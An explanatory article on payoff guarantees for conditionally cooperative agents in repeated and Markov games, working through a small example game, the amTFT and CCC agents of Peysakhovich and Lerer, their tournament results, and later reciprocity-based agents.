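# Payoff guarantees for conditionally cooperative agents: what holds against best-responding learners and what fails against adversaries

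## What is a conditionally cooperative strategy, and what does it fall back on?

A conditionally cooperative strategy is a rule for dealing repeatedly with the same partner. The player cooperates as long as some condition holds, usually that the partner has also been cooperating, and otherwise switches to a less generous fallback strategy. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. In game theory, the study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide, these strategies matter because they let self-interested players sustain cooperation that would collapse in a single encounter.

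In *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) built software agents that cooperate while their own average reward stays above a threshold and otherwise play their half of a known equilibrium. They argued that such an agent earns at least the equilibrium payoff in the long run if its partner is a learner who ends up best-responding, but that it has no general guarantee against an adversary. One small game is enough to explain the terms "equilibrium" and "best-responding."

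### A small game with a destructive move

The agent and its partner choose their moves at the same time. The partner can cooperate, defect or destroy. The agent can cooperate, defect or exit. Each cell of the table lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −4, −1 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −4, 0 |
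| **Agent exits** | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, −1 |

The four cells at the top left are the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in Littman and Stone's *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* and Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). The other two moves, Destroy and Exit, are additions to that game. Destroy never earns the partner anything, and it leaves the agent with −4 unless the agent has exited. Exit gives the agent 0.5 whatever the partner does.

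A policy is a complete plan for choosing moves, which may include randomness. A best response to the partner's policy is any policy that earns at least as much against it as any other. Defecting is the agent's best response if the partner cooperates, earning 5 rather than 3 or 0.5, and also if the partner defects, earning 1 rather than 0 or 0.5. Exit is the best response only against Destroy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone.

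Defect earns the partner 5, 1 or 0, depending on whether the agent cooperates, defects or exits, while Destroy earns it −1, 0 or −1. Defect earns more whatever the agent does, so it strictly dominates Destroy. A partner that cares only about its own payoff therefore has no reason to destroy, and no equilibrium can include Destroy, even as an occasional random move.

With that column gone, Defect strictly dominates the agent's other two moves. It earns 5 against a cooperating partner and 1 against a defecting one, while Cooperate earns 3 and 0, and Exit earns 0.5 in both cases. The agent defects, and the partner's best response is to defect as well, which earns it 1 rather than 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single round and gives each player 1.

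The order of these steps matters. While the Destroy column remains in the table, Defect does not dominate any of the agent's other moves, because against Destroy it ties with Cooperate at −4 and does much worse than Exit. To justify defecting, the agent must first rule out the partner playing Destroy, which it can do only by assuming something about what the partner wants. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about such chains of elimination in general. A player can learn from its own rewards which of its own moves are always bad, but every later step requires a view of the other player's incentives.

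Mutual defection is also a poor result, since mutual cooperation would have given each player 3. Peysakhovich and Lerer define cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of the two payoffs. In this game, both players cooperate under those policies, for a total of 6, and no other cell adds up to more than 5. Peysakhovich and Lerer call a game a social dilemma if a player whose partner follows the cooperative policy always does better by departing from it. The game in the table is a social dilemma because either player can turn its 3 into a 5 by defecting while the other cooperates.

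### Repeated play and games that change

In a repeated game, the players face the same payoff table every round, and a policy can make each move depend on everything that has happened so far. There are two common ways to combine the payoffs from all the rounds. The average payoff is the total divided by the number of rounds, as that number grows without limit. The discounted payoff gives each round a weight that shrinks by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, from one round to the next. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ puts it on the same scale as a single round's payoff.

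The choice between discounted and average payoffs affects how much a guarantee protects the agent. With γ = 0.9, the first round carries a tenth of the total weight, so an early loss noticeably lowers the discounted payoff. The long-run average does not depend on any finite stretch of play. An agent could lose 4 in each of the first thousand rounds and still have a long-run average of 3. Peysakhovich and Lerer state their results for averages.

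Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium, with an average payoff of 1 for each player, but repetition adds many others. The folk theorem, which Garrido-Merchán gives in the version Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986, applies when players are patient enough, meaning that γ is close to 1. Under mild conditions, any pair of average payoffs the game can produce is then the result of some equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the other could hold it down to. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, both players must get more than 1. In the larger table the limits are lower, because the partner can hold the agent to 0.5 by destroying and the agent can hold the partner to 0 by exiting. Some equilibria of the repeated game therefore give the agent only about 0.6.

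The agent therefore falls back on its half of one particular equilibrium that it knows. This fallback policy is usually written π^D, and the agent's average payoff when both players follow that equilibrium is written ρ_DD. In the example, π^D is to defect in every round, and ρ_DD is 1. The cooperative policy, π^C, is to cooperate in every round.

Markov games add a state that changes with play, so cooperation and defection have to be defined as policies rather than single moves. In each round, the current state and the two players' moves determine the rewards and the probability of each possible next state. A repeated game is a Markov game with only one state. Peysakhovich and Lerer use the example of a lake with a player on each side. Fish appear young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 to the player who catches it, and a mature one is worth 3. Cooperating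 means leaving the young fish for one's partner, and defecting means catching everything within reach. Both policies play out over many steps, and a player cannot see what happens on the other side of the lake.

### Tit-for-tat, and what to do when cooperation fails

Tit-for-tat is the standard example of conditional cooperation because its logic is easy to check. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, a partner facing a tit-for-tat player earns a higher average payoff by always cooperating than by always defecting or by alternating between the two. Always cooperating earns 3 a round. Always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so the long-run average is 1. Alternating, starting with defection, earns 5 and 0 in turn, for an average of 2.5.

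Under discounting, steady cooperation is the best response to tit-for-tat only if the partner is patient enough, and Garrido-Merchán puts the threshold at γ = 2/3. At γ = 0.6, on a per-round scale, steady cooperation yields 3 and steady defection 2.6, but alternating between cooperation and defection yields 3.125. At γ = 0.8, alternation yields about 2.78, so cooperation is best. Grim trigger, a harsher strategy that defects forever after a single defection, needs only γ = 1/2. Tit-for-tat needs more patience from the partner because it punishes for one round and then forgives.

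Two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium if they are patient enough. They always cooperate with each other, so each earns exactly what an unconditional cooperator would earn in its place, and no deviation does better once γ reaches 2/3. Peysakhovich and Lerer remark in passing that the pair is not in equilibrium, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. Always cooperating is a best response for patient players, but it is not the only one, since tit-for-tat does equally well.

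A more serious problem with tit-for-tat is that it does not carry over to other games. A player must be able to see what its partner did, which the players at the lake cannot, and must know what each action will lead to. It also needs a matching action to copy, and even in the small table the agent has no Destroy action to answer its partner's. A conditional cooperator that works across games needs a separate rule for what to do once cooperation has failed.

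Littman and Stone's strategy, Godfather, falls back on punishment. It picks a pair of moves that gives both players more than either could secure alone, and plays its half. If the partner does not play the other half, Godfather spends the next round holding the partner's payoff as low as it can, even if that lowers its own. In the prisoner's dilemma this is exactly tit-for-tat. In chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve, punishing can leave Godfather with less than it could secure alone. With Littman and Stone's payoffs, a player who swerves is sure of at least 1.5, but Godfather has to punish by driving straight, and if the partner does the same, Godfather gets only 1.

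Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents fall back on an equilibrium instead. The table shows that this threatens the partner less than the harshest punishment does, but can earn the agent more. If the agent punishes as hard as it can, it exits, which limits the partner to 0 and leaves the agent with 0.5. If it plays its half of the equilibrium, it defects, which allows the partner as much as 1 and earns the agent 1 if the partner also defects.

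### The security level

Both fallbacks can be measured against what the agent could get with no help from anyone. For each policy the agent might follow, find the partner's policy that would hurt it most, and note what the agent would earn then. The highest of these worst-case payoffs is the agent's security level, also called its maximin value, and a policy that achieves it is a maximin policy. If ρ(π, σ) stands for the agent's average payoff when it follows π and its partner follows σ, the security level is

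v = max over π of ( min over σ of ρ(π, σ) ).

The lecture notes *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies* explain security strategies by imagining opponents who can foresee the player's choice and want to do the player as much damage as possible. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, which founded game theory, similarly defines the amount a player can secure even if the opponent is "guided by the desire to inflict a loss" (quoted in Ismail's *Maximin equilibrium*, 2014).

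In the example the worst case for Cooperate is −4, for Defect −4 and for Exit 0.5. Randomising does not help: for every percentage point of probability that the agent moves from Exit to either of the other moves, a destroying partner costs it another 0.045. The agent's security level is therefore 0.5, and exiting is its only maximin policy for a single round. Repetition changes nothing about the level, since the agent can exit every time and the partner can destroy every time. (In other games randomising does help. The lecture notes have one in which the row player can secure 3 with a fixed move, and a mix of its two moves in proportions of four to one raises that to 3.6.)

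No equilibrium pays a player less than its security level. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, give the short standard proof. Write σ^D for the partner's half of the equilibrium and π^M for a maximin policy of the agent. Then

ρ_DD = ρ(π^D, σ^D) ≥ ρ(π^M, σ^D), because π^D is a best response to σ^D;

ρ(π^M, σ^D) ≥ v, because π^M earns at least v against every policy, σ^D included.

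In the example, this holds because 1 is more than 0.5. The same argument works for the partner, whose equilibrium payoff of 1 is above its security level of 0.

The proof compares payoffs on the assumption that the partner is playing σ^D. It does not show that the agent can secure ρ_DD, or even v, by playing π^D against an arbitrary partner. Hargreaves Heap and Seven discuss a two-by-two game of John Harsanyi's in which the row player's equilibrium payoff and security level are both 1.5. If the row player follows its equilibrium policy and the column player switches to always choosing the second column, the row player's payoff drops to 0.4, while the column player's stays at 1.6.

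In the running example the gap is wider. Defect is the agent's half of the only single-round equilibrium and earns 1 there, twice what Exit would, but its worst case is −4. Only strict dominance keeps the partner from causing that worst case, and it deters only a partner who wants a high payoff for itself. What can a conditionally cooperative agent be sure of earning if its partner pursues its own payoff, and what if the partner does not?

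## How is such an agent built, and how did it do in tests?

Peysakhovich and Lerer designed two conditionally cooperative agents for games too large to write out as a table. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) presented the earlier one, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). amTFT estimates how much its partner has gained by defecting, then defects long enough to cancel that gain. The later agent, consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), compares its own average reward with a threshold.

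Both agents can practise a game without limit before the test. Each then plays one long game with an unknown partner. In the usual setting of the folk theorem, players repeat a game many times and can threaten to defect in the next repetition. An amTFT or CCC agent has no next repetition, so it must respond to a defection within the same game.

### Learning to cooperate and to defect

The agents learn π^C and π^D through self-play, in which two learners play the game with each other thousands of times. Each learner is a neural network that chooses moves, and training makes the moves that led to higher rewards more likely. The two training runs differ only in the rewards.

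In the selfish run, each learner receives its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment. If learning converges, neither learner can find a better policy against the other, so the two policies are approximately a Nash equilibrium. The agent keeps its own policy from this pair as π^D. In the prosocial run, each learner receives the sum of both rewards, so they search together for the pair of policies with the highest total. The agent keeps its own policy from that pair as π^C. In the example game, the selfish run should end in mutual defection and the prosocial run in mutual cooperation.

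The prosocial run is more reliable than the selfish run. The standard convergence results for reinforcement learning cover the prosocial run because it has a single goal, but they don't cover the selfish run, where each learner keeps changing the problem that the other is trying to solve. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the selfish run converges. Any guarantee that requires π^D to be half of an equilibrium therefore depends on this assumption and on how well a neural network can represent the equilibrium.

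Self-play alone did not reliably discover conditional cooperation when Lerer and Peysakhovich tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The learners could remember the previous round, so tit-for-tat and grim trigger were both available to them, and every game began as if both players had just cooperated. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the payoffs made it the dominant move, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma. Both agents therefore learn the two policies by self-play but follow a handwritten rule for switching between them.

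### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

At each step, the amTFT agent compares its partner's action with the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place. If the two differ, the agent estimates what the partner gained:

d = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a^C).

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the partner can expect if it takes action a in state s and both players cooperate from then on. The partner's actual action is a, and the cooperative one is a^C. The agent adds this debit d to a running total W and cooperates until W exceeds a fixed limit T. It then follows π^D for k steps, resets W to zero and returns to π^C. It chooses k so that the partner's loss from k steps of mutual defection exceeds its gain by a safety factor m greater than 1.

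In the example game, a partner who defects while the agent cooperates earns 5 instead of 3, so d is 2. In each round of mutual defection, the partner loses 2 because it earns 1 instead of 3. Suppose that T is 0, m is 1.5 and there is no discounting. The partner must lose more than 3, so the agent defects for two rounds. A partner who always defects then earns 5, 1 and 1 in a repeating cycle, for an average of 2.33 per round, compared with 3 if it had cooperated.

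The agent earns 0, 1 and 1 in the same cycle, an average of 0.67, which is less than the 1 it would get by always defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge in a footnote that a pure defector can exploit amTFT forever in an endless game, because each return to cooperation offers a new opportunity. They suggest increasing the safety factor after every defection phase, which would make these opportunities increasingly rare.

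In a large game, the agent estimates d by simulating future play. It runs one batch of copies of the game in which the partner starts with the action it actually took, and an equal batch in which the partner starts with the cooperative action. Both players then follow their cooperative policies for a set number of steps, and the debit is the difference in the partner's average reward between the two batches. This takes a lot of computation at every step. A neural network trained to predict Q would need less, but any bias in its predictions would accumulate in the running total. The network would also have to be accurate about moves that cooperators never make and that it has therefore rarely seen.

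Because the debit measures value, a partner that takes a different route to the same result has debits that average out to zero, and amTFT keeps cooperating. But the agent has to see its partner's actions and know its partner's rewards. The debit also measures only the partner's gain, not the agent's loss. In the example game, a partner who plays Destroy against a cooperating agent earns −1 instead of 3, so d is −4. The running total goes down and the agent keeps cooperating, although it has just lost 4.

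### Consequentialist conditional cooperation

CCC needs to know neither the partner's actions nor its rewards during play. The agent cooperates as long as its own average is above the threshold

τ = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD.

Here ρ_CC is the agent's long-run average payoff when both players cooperate, and ρ_CD is its average when it cooperates and its partner defects. The leniency α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the threshold lies below ρ_CC. In the example game ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so a leniency of 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7. The partner can defect in just under one round in ten without bringing the agent's average down to the threshold.

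Suppose the agent cooperates in the first round, before it has an average to check. Against a partner who always defects, it earns 0 in that round. Its average is then below 2.7, so it defects and earns 1 in every later round, which never raises the average to 2.7. Because it loses only in the first round, its long-run average is 1, compared with 0.67 for the amTFT agent above.

CCC is less forgiving than amTFT. If a partner defects for ten rounds and then cooperates, the CCC agent has earned 9 in total, or 0.9 a round, and continues to defect. It now earns 5 a round while its partner earns nothing, and after eight such rounds its average passes 2.7 and it cooperates again. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize." The longer the partner has defected, the more of these rounds it must accept. After 1,000 rounds of defection, it would need to accept 740, and a partner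 who discounts the future might well decide that this is not worth it. An amTFT agent would have resumed cooperation after two rounds, whatever had happened before.

The threshold τ compares long-run averages, and a real game is finite. Early on, a run of bad luck can pull the average down even if the partner is cooperating perfectly. The game may have started in a poor state, or the partner may have learned a slightly different version of cooperation. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore replace τ with a threshold that changes over time, which the agent calculates from simulated games:

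1. The agent simulates one batch of games between two cooperators and another between a cooperator and a defector, and records its own total reward up to each step.
2. In the first batch, it looks for a low but not exceptional result, such as the total that only a tenth of the games fall below. In the second batch, it takes the mean.
3. It combines the two numbers with weights 1 − α and α, as in the formula for τ. If its real total is below the result, it plays π^D, and otherwise π^C.

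The tests used 32 simulated games of each kind, which advanced one step whenever the real game did. The agent could also calculate the thresholds once in advance and reuse them. Taking a low result from the cooperative games or raising α makes the agent slower to mistake an unlucky cooperator for a defector, but also slower to notice a real defector.

### What the construction assumes

CCC relies on *reward ergodicity*. When any two policies play each other for long enough, their average reward must settle at a value that does not depend on where the game started, so the effect of a bad start fades. Without this property, the agent's past average reward might be a poor guide to how its partner behaves now. The assumption excludes games in which a single move can do permanent damage. The amTFT agent does not need it, because it considers the likely consequences of each action rather than the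 results so far.

Both agents assume that cooperative policies are *exchangeable*. This means that if several pairs of policies reach the highest total payoff, one player's policy from any pair also reaches it when combined with the other player's policy from any other pair. Driving conventions are not exchangeable, because two drivers can cooperate by both keeping left or both keeping right, but not by each choosing a different side.

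Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when this assumption fails, using a coin-collecting game. The arrangement with the highest total favours one player, so an agent could reasonably prefer a more equal one. They trained versions of amTFT on different ideas of a good outcome and scored each pair from 0, for a breakdown of cooperation, to 1, for the best result by at least one of those ideas. Two agents that aimed for the highest total scored 0.82. When the second agent aimed for a more equal outcome, the score dropped to 0.12. Agents sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for defection and punished it. When the second agent was willing to accept either arrangement, the score recovered to 0.69, but a partner that refuses to compromise can then get the arrangement it prefers.

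Finally, the *fallback must be worse than cooperation for both players* in the long run. Otherwise the partner would have nothing to lose when the agent stops cooperating. For amTFT, playing the fallback equilibrium must also be the partner's best response even during a defection phase of limited length, because the agent would otherwise misjudge how much payoff the partner loses during that phase. For CCC, an agent that mixes some π^D into its cooperation with a cooperative partner must also earn at least ρ_CC.

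That last condition fails if cooperating takes several steps. If cooperation means walking to the left side of a room and defection means walking to the right, an agent that keeps switching between them stays in the middle and earns nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer propose two thresholds, a lower one for stopping cooperation and a higher one for resuming it. The agent then follows each policy for longer and longer stretches.

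The example game meets all these conditions. It has only one state and one cooperative pair of moves, mutual defection gives each player 1 instead of 3, and the agent can raise its average above 3 by sometimes defecting against a cooperator.

### Three games and three measures

In Fishery, the game with the lake, each player moves around its own 5-by-5 grid and catches a fish by walking over it. Selfish agents learned to catch every fish, and prosocial agents learned to spare the young ones.

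Coins is a two-player game on a grid that both players can see. Coins in the two players' colours appear at random. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Selfish agents took every coin, and prosocial agents took only those of their own colour.

The Pong Player's Dilemma changes the rewards of the Atari game Pong, a simple form of table tennis. The player who scores a point earns 1 and the other loses 2, so every point lowers their combined reward. The agents' networks learned from the pixels on the screen. Selfish agents tried to win each point, and prosocial agents hit the ball gently back and forth.

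Both papers judge a strategy X by three numbers, which depend on how it does against itself, against a pure cooperator C and against a pure defector D:

- **SelfMatch** is what X earns when it plays another copy of X.
- **Safety** is what X earns against D, minus what D earns against D.
- **IncentC** is what a partner earns by cooperating with X, minus what it would earn by defecting against X.

A negative Safety score means that X earned less against a defector than it would have by following π^D from the start. Two defectors play the fallback equilibrium, so X earned less than the equilibrium payoff over that game.

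To illustrate the measures, the table gives total payoffs over 99 rounds of the example game, with the same settings for amTFT and CCC as before.

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 297 | −99 | −198 |
| Always defect | 99 | 0 | −99 |
| amTFT | 297 | −33 | 66 |
| CCC | 297 | −1 | 194 |

Both conditional cooperators have negative Safety scores. The CCC agent loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. The amTFT agent loses 1 in every three-round cycle, so its average loss per round does not shrink towards zero. Safety scores from a game of one fixed length cannot distinguish these two cases.

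### Results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich reported that amTFT agents in Coins earned 63 with each other (SelfMatch), compared with 68 for pure cooperators and 2 for pure defectors. A partner playing against amTFT earned 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting, a difference of 33 (IncentC). Against a defector, amTFT earned −14, which is 16 less than the 2 it would have earned by defecting from the start, so its Safety was −16. Pure cooperators had a Safety of −58.

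The same tournament included a version of grim trigger that counted any action as a defection if its own cooperative policy would have chosen differently. Two such agents earned 2 when paired with each other, no more than two defectors did. Independently trained cooperators rarely make the same moves, so this strategy counted harmless differences as defections almost at once. The result shows how much amTFT gains from judging actions by their value.

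The two papers give different figures for amTFT in the Pong Player's Dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich first reported −2 for SelfMatch, −1 for Safety and 2.5 for IncentC. Peysakhovich and Lerer later reused the same 18 pairs of trained agents and reported −1.6, −5.2 and 2.6. The Safety figures differ most, and the later one is probably closer to the truth. The earlier paper's table of results for each pairing shows amTFT earning −11 against a defector and two defectors earning −7 each, which gives a Safety of −4 rather than −1.

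Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested both agents in a riskier version of Pong. The scoring player still earned 1 point, but the other player had a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing, so the expected loss was still 2. Their results for both versions follow.

| Strategy | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: Safety | Pong: IncentC | Risky: SelfMatch | Risky: Safety | Risky: IncentC |
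|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC did at least as well as amTFT on all three measures, with much less computation. The differences were small, and so was the pool of trained agents, but nothing suggests that CCC did worse because it ignored its partner's actions. It also did about as well as amTFT in Coins, on a larger board. In Fishery, where a player cannot see what its partner does, CCC agents soon protected themselves against defectors while continuing to cooperate with cooperators. Agents in these tournaments played with partners they had never trained with, so their cooperation did not depend on habits developed together.

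CCC did worse than amTFT in Risky Pong. Its Safety fell to −12.2, and its IncentC turned negative, meaning that a partner earned 5.7 more by defecting against it than by cooperating. CCC can detect a defector only through its own losses, and in this game the losses come late. After conceding ten points, it still has a 35% chance of having lost nothing. By the time it takes a heavy loss, much of the 1,000-step game may be over. amTFT can respond sooner because it estimates the value of a partner's action as soon as the partner takes it. Its Safety was −3.1, and its IncentC stayed positive at 2.5.

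These results are consistent with CCC's long-run guarantee. In a long enough game, the average loss per point would settle at 2, the agent would fall back, and the early losses would count for less and less. Peysakhovich and Lerer say that the time needed depends on how random the rewards are and how quickly the starting state stops affecting the game. They do not give a bound, so we cannot tell from the theory whether 1,000 steps, or 100,000, would be enough for a particular game.

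However, amTFT cooperated with itself less well than CCC did in risky Pong, earning −3.6 to CCC's −0.2. Noise in the estimated debits is a likely reason. In their own version of amTFT, Stastny and colleagues found that long simulations made the debit so variable that the agent falsely detected defections, so they compared only the immediate rewards of the two actions instead.

The partners in these tournaments were cooperators, selfish defectors and other conditional cooperators. The defectors did a lot of damage, since in both Coins and Pong the victim loses twice what the defector gains, but they had learned to do it only when it raised their own payoff. Neither paper included a partner trained to lower the agent's payoff, so a Safety score doesn't measure how the agent would do against one.

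### Later agents

Several groups have since changed parts of this design. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends it to more than two players. If Ann can help only Bob, Bob only Carol, and Carol only Ann, then Bob cannot repay Ann directly, so ordinary tit-for-tat does not work. The paper's agent keeps the learned policies but uses a graph of who can help whom to decide whether to cooperate.

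*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes an agent, the Reciprocator, that keeps a running tally as amTFT does but does not switch between two stored policies. The tally is how much the partner's actions have helped or harmed the agent's expected return, minus the agent's influence on the partner. The agent receives an additional reward for returning the favour or the harm. It needs no training before it meets its partner, since both learn at the same time.

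In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners playing each other earned −1.98 each. When an ordinary learner played a Reciprocator, the learner earned −1.06 and the Reciprocator earned −1.03. Cooperation was not always stable. In games that the learners had to sample move by move, the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner once the partner became predictable, then returned to cooperating when the partner defected more. The Reciprocator has no equilibrium policy to fall back on, so it lacks the kind of payoff guarantee that CCC has.

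Language models can learn similar behaviour without separate policies for cooperating and defecting. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, and trained with Advantage Alignment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about dividing goods, the agents earned close to the cooperative payoff with copies of themselves and with partners who always cooperated, and defected against partners who always defected. Lerer and Peysakhovich had used essentially the same three kinds of partner.

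*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) introduces the closest recent relative of amTFT. This agent never sees its partner's rewards, even in training. It estimates what a situation is worth to its partner by calculating what the situation would be worth to itself if the two changed places. It adds this value to its own when it learns to cooperate and subtracts it when it learns to defect. This method requires both players to have the same actions and the same kind of incentives, so it would not work in the example game, where only the partner can destroy and only the agent can exit.

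The switching rule is simpler too. At each step, the agent calculates how much worse the partner's move was for the agent than the move the agent would have made in the partner's place. It keeps a running sum of these shortfalls, which cannot go below zero. When the sum passes a limit, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps and then starts again. Unlike amTFT, this rule counts a harmful move against the partner even if the partner gains nothing from it, because the shortfall measures the agent's own loss.

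Morri and colleagues tested the agent with a partner that learned through PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In their prisoner's dilemma, where two cooperators earn a total of 6, two PPO learners ended up with a total of 2. A version of the agent that always cooperated earned 0.7, while its PPO partner earned 3.7. With the switching rule, the agent and its partner earned a total of 5.99, whether the agent had learned its policies beforehand or was still learning them.

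Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a game in which players must clean a river so that apples will grow, and can "zap" each other out of action for five rounds. The total reward was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 for PPO with the switching agent and 18 for PPO with the agent that always cooperated, although the results varied a lot between runs. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 when two cooperative versions played each other. The main difficulty in this game is dividing the work, and punishing a partner doesn't help much with that.

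Morri and colleagues also changed the agent's fallback to a defecting policy that aims partly to make the partner worse off. Stastny and colleagues had gone further in 2021, using a fallback that minimises the partner's reward. Like the punishment in Littman and Stone's Godfather, such a fallback need not be the agent's strategy in an equilibrium. In the example game, suppose an agent maximises its own payoff minus w times its partner's. Against a defecting partner, it values Defect at 1 − w and Exit at 0.5, so it exits whenever w is greater than 0.5 and gives up half the equilibrium payoff.

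## Why does the fallback secure the equilibrium payoff against a best-responding partner?

A CCC agent plays its half of an equilibrium whenever its average reward is at or below the threshold τ. A partner who wants to maximize its own payoff can then do no better than play the other half, and if it does, the agent earns the equilibrium payoff ρ_DD. Peysakhovich and Lerer give this argument in one sentence. A full argument must also cover partners who never push the agent into this fallback, and it needs three conditions that the sentence leaves out. The theorem they prove in detail is instead about cooperating partners and how much a defecting partner can earn.

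### The CCC theorem

The theorem has two parts, both about the long run:

1. **Cooperation Wins.** If the partner always follows the cooperative policy π^C, each player's average converges to what it would earn if both always cooperated.
2. **Defecting Doesn't Pay.** If the partner's policy gives the agent a long-run average below τ, the partner's own average is at most its equilibrium payoff, which is less than it would have earned by cooperating.

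In the example game, a partner who cooperates earns 3 a round, and one who lowers the agent's average below τ earns at most 1.

The first part needs a proof because rewards can be random, so an agent may fall back after a run of bad luck with a perfectly good partner. Suppose that mutual cooperation paid the agent 6 or 0 on the toss of a coin, instead of a certain 3. With τ at 2.7, half of all games would start with a 0, and the agent would defect in the second round. It would earn 5 from its cooperating partner, defect once more for another 5, and return to cooperation with an average of 3.33. The proof shows that such lapses eventually stop:

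1. The agent builds up a reserve. By assumption, it averages at least ρ_CC against a cooperator even if it sometimes falls back. Since ρ_CC is more than τ, its total reward after t rounds exceeds tτ by an amount that grows without limit.
2. A large enough reserve lasts forever. Suppose both players cooperate from some round on. Because the game is reward-ergodic, there is a number of rounds t₀ after which the average over these new rounds almost certainly stays above τ. Only the first t₀ of them can do any harm, and rewards are bounded, so the harm is bounded too. If the reserve covers it, the agent never falls back again.

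The chance that either step fails can be made as small as we like by waiting longer. The agent therefore falls back only finitely many times, and both averages converge to the cooperative payoffs. (Peysakhovich and Lerer set the reserve at t₀ times the largest possible loss in one round. This is slightly too small, because the total the agent must stay above also rises by τ every round, but doubling the reserve fixes it.)

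If the agent's average converges to a value below τ, it eventually stays below τ, and the agent plays π^D in every round after that. The finitely many earlier rounds do not affect the long-run average. Since π^D is the agent's policy in an equilibrium, the partner cannot earn more than the equilibrium payoff against it.

### From the partner's payoff to the agent's

Neither part gives the agent's payoff against a best-responding partner. To find that payoff, suppose the agent's average settles at some value r.

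- If r is at least τ, the agent earns at least ρ_DD, provided that τ is itself at least ρ_DD.
- If r is below τ, the agent ends up playing π^D in every round. The partner best-responds to π^D, and if it does so by playing the other half of the equilibrium, the agent earns ρ_DD.

So the agent earns at least ρ_DD either way. But "best-responding" can mean two things here, and they lead to different outcomes.

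A *farsighted* partner best-responds to the agent's whole rule, including the switch between policies. It never lets r end up below τ, because it would then earn at most 1 instead of the 3 it would get from steady cooperation. Against this partner, the fallback works only as a threat, and the agent's payoff depends on its choice of τ.

A *shortsighted* partner best-responds to the agent's current behavior. It defects whether the agent is cooperating or defecting, since defecting gives it a higher payoff in both cases. It soon faces an agent that always defects, and never learns that cooperating for a while would lead the agent to cooperate again. With this partner, the agent actually plays the fallback, and the agent's payoff depends on how the partner responds to π^D.

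### How much a farsighted partner cheats

Full cooperation is not the best reply to CCC. With a leniency α of 0.05, the value Peysakhovich and Lerer use to illustrate the threshold in Fishery, the threshold τ in the example game is 2.85. A partner can cooperate for twenty rounds and defect in the 21st, which leaves the agent with a total of 60 and an average of 2.857. This is still above τ, so the agent keeps cooperating. The partner can defect again in rounds 41, 61 and so on without pushing the agent's average below τ. In the long run it defects in one round out of twenty, so the agent averages 2.85 and the partner 3.1.

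The partner cannot average more than 3.1. In every cell of the payoff table, the partner's payoff plus two-thirds of the agent's is at most 5. So if the agent averages at least 2.85, the partner averages at most 5 − (2/3 × 2.85) = 3.1. If the agent averages less, it switches permanently to its fallback, and the partner gets no more than 1.

For any leniency, the same calculation gives the agent exactly τ, which is 3 − 3α, and the partner 3 + 2α.

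| Leniency α | Agent's average (τ) | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.85 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 4.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

The theorem is consistent with this. It compares full cooperation with policies that push the agent below τ, and does not cover a partner who cheats without pushing the agent below τ.

The last row shows why the floor needs a limit on leniency. Peysakhovich and Lerer allow any α between 0 and 1. With α at 0.8, the agent goes on cooperating while its partner defects in four rounds out of five, and earns 0.6 a round. It would have earned 1 by always defecting. To rule this out, τ must be at least ρ_DD, and rearranging the formula for τ gives

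α ≤ (ρ_CC − ρ_DD) / (ρ_CC − ρ_CD).

In the example, the limit is (3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = 2/3. An agent can check this before it meets its partner, because it can simulate two defectors as easily as two cooperators. Without the condition, the argument guarantees only the lower of τ and ρ_DD.

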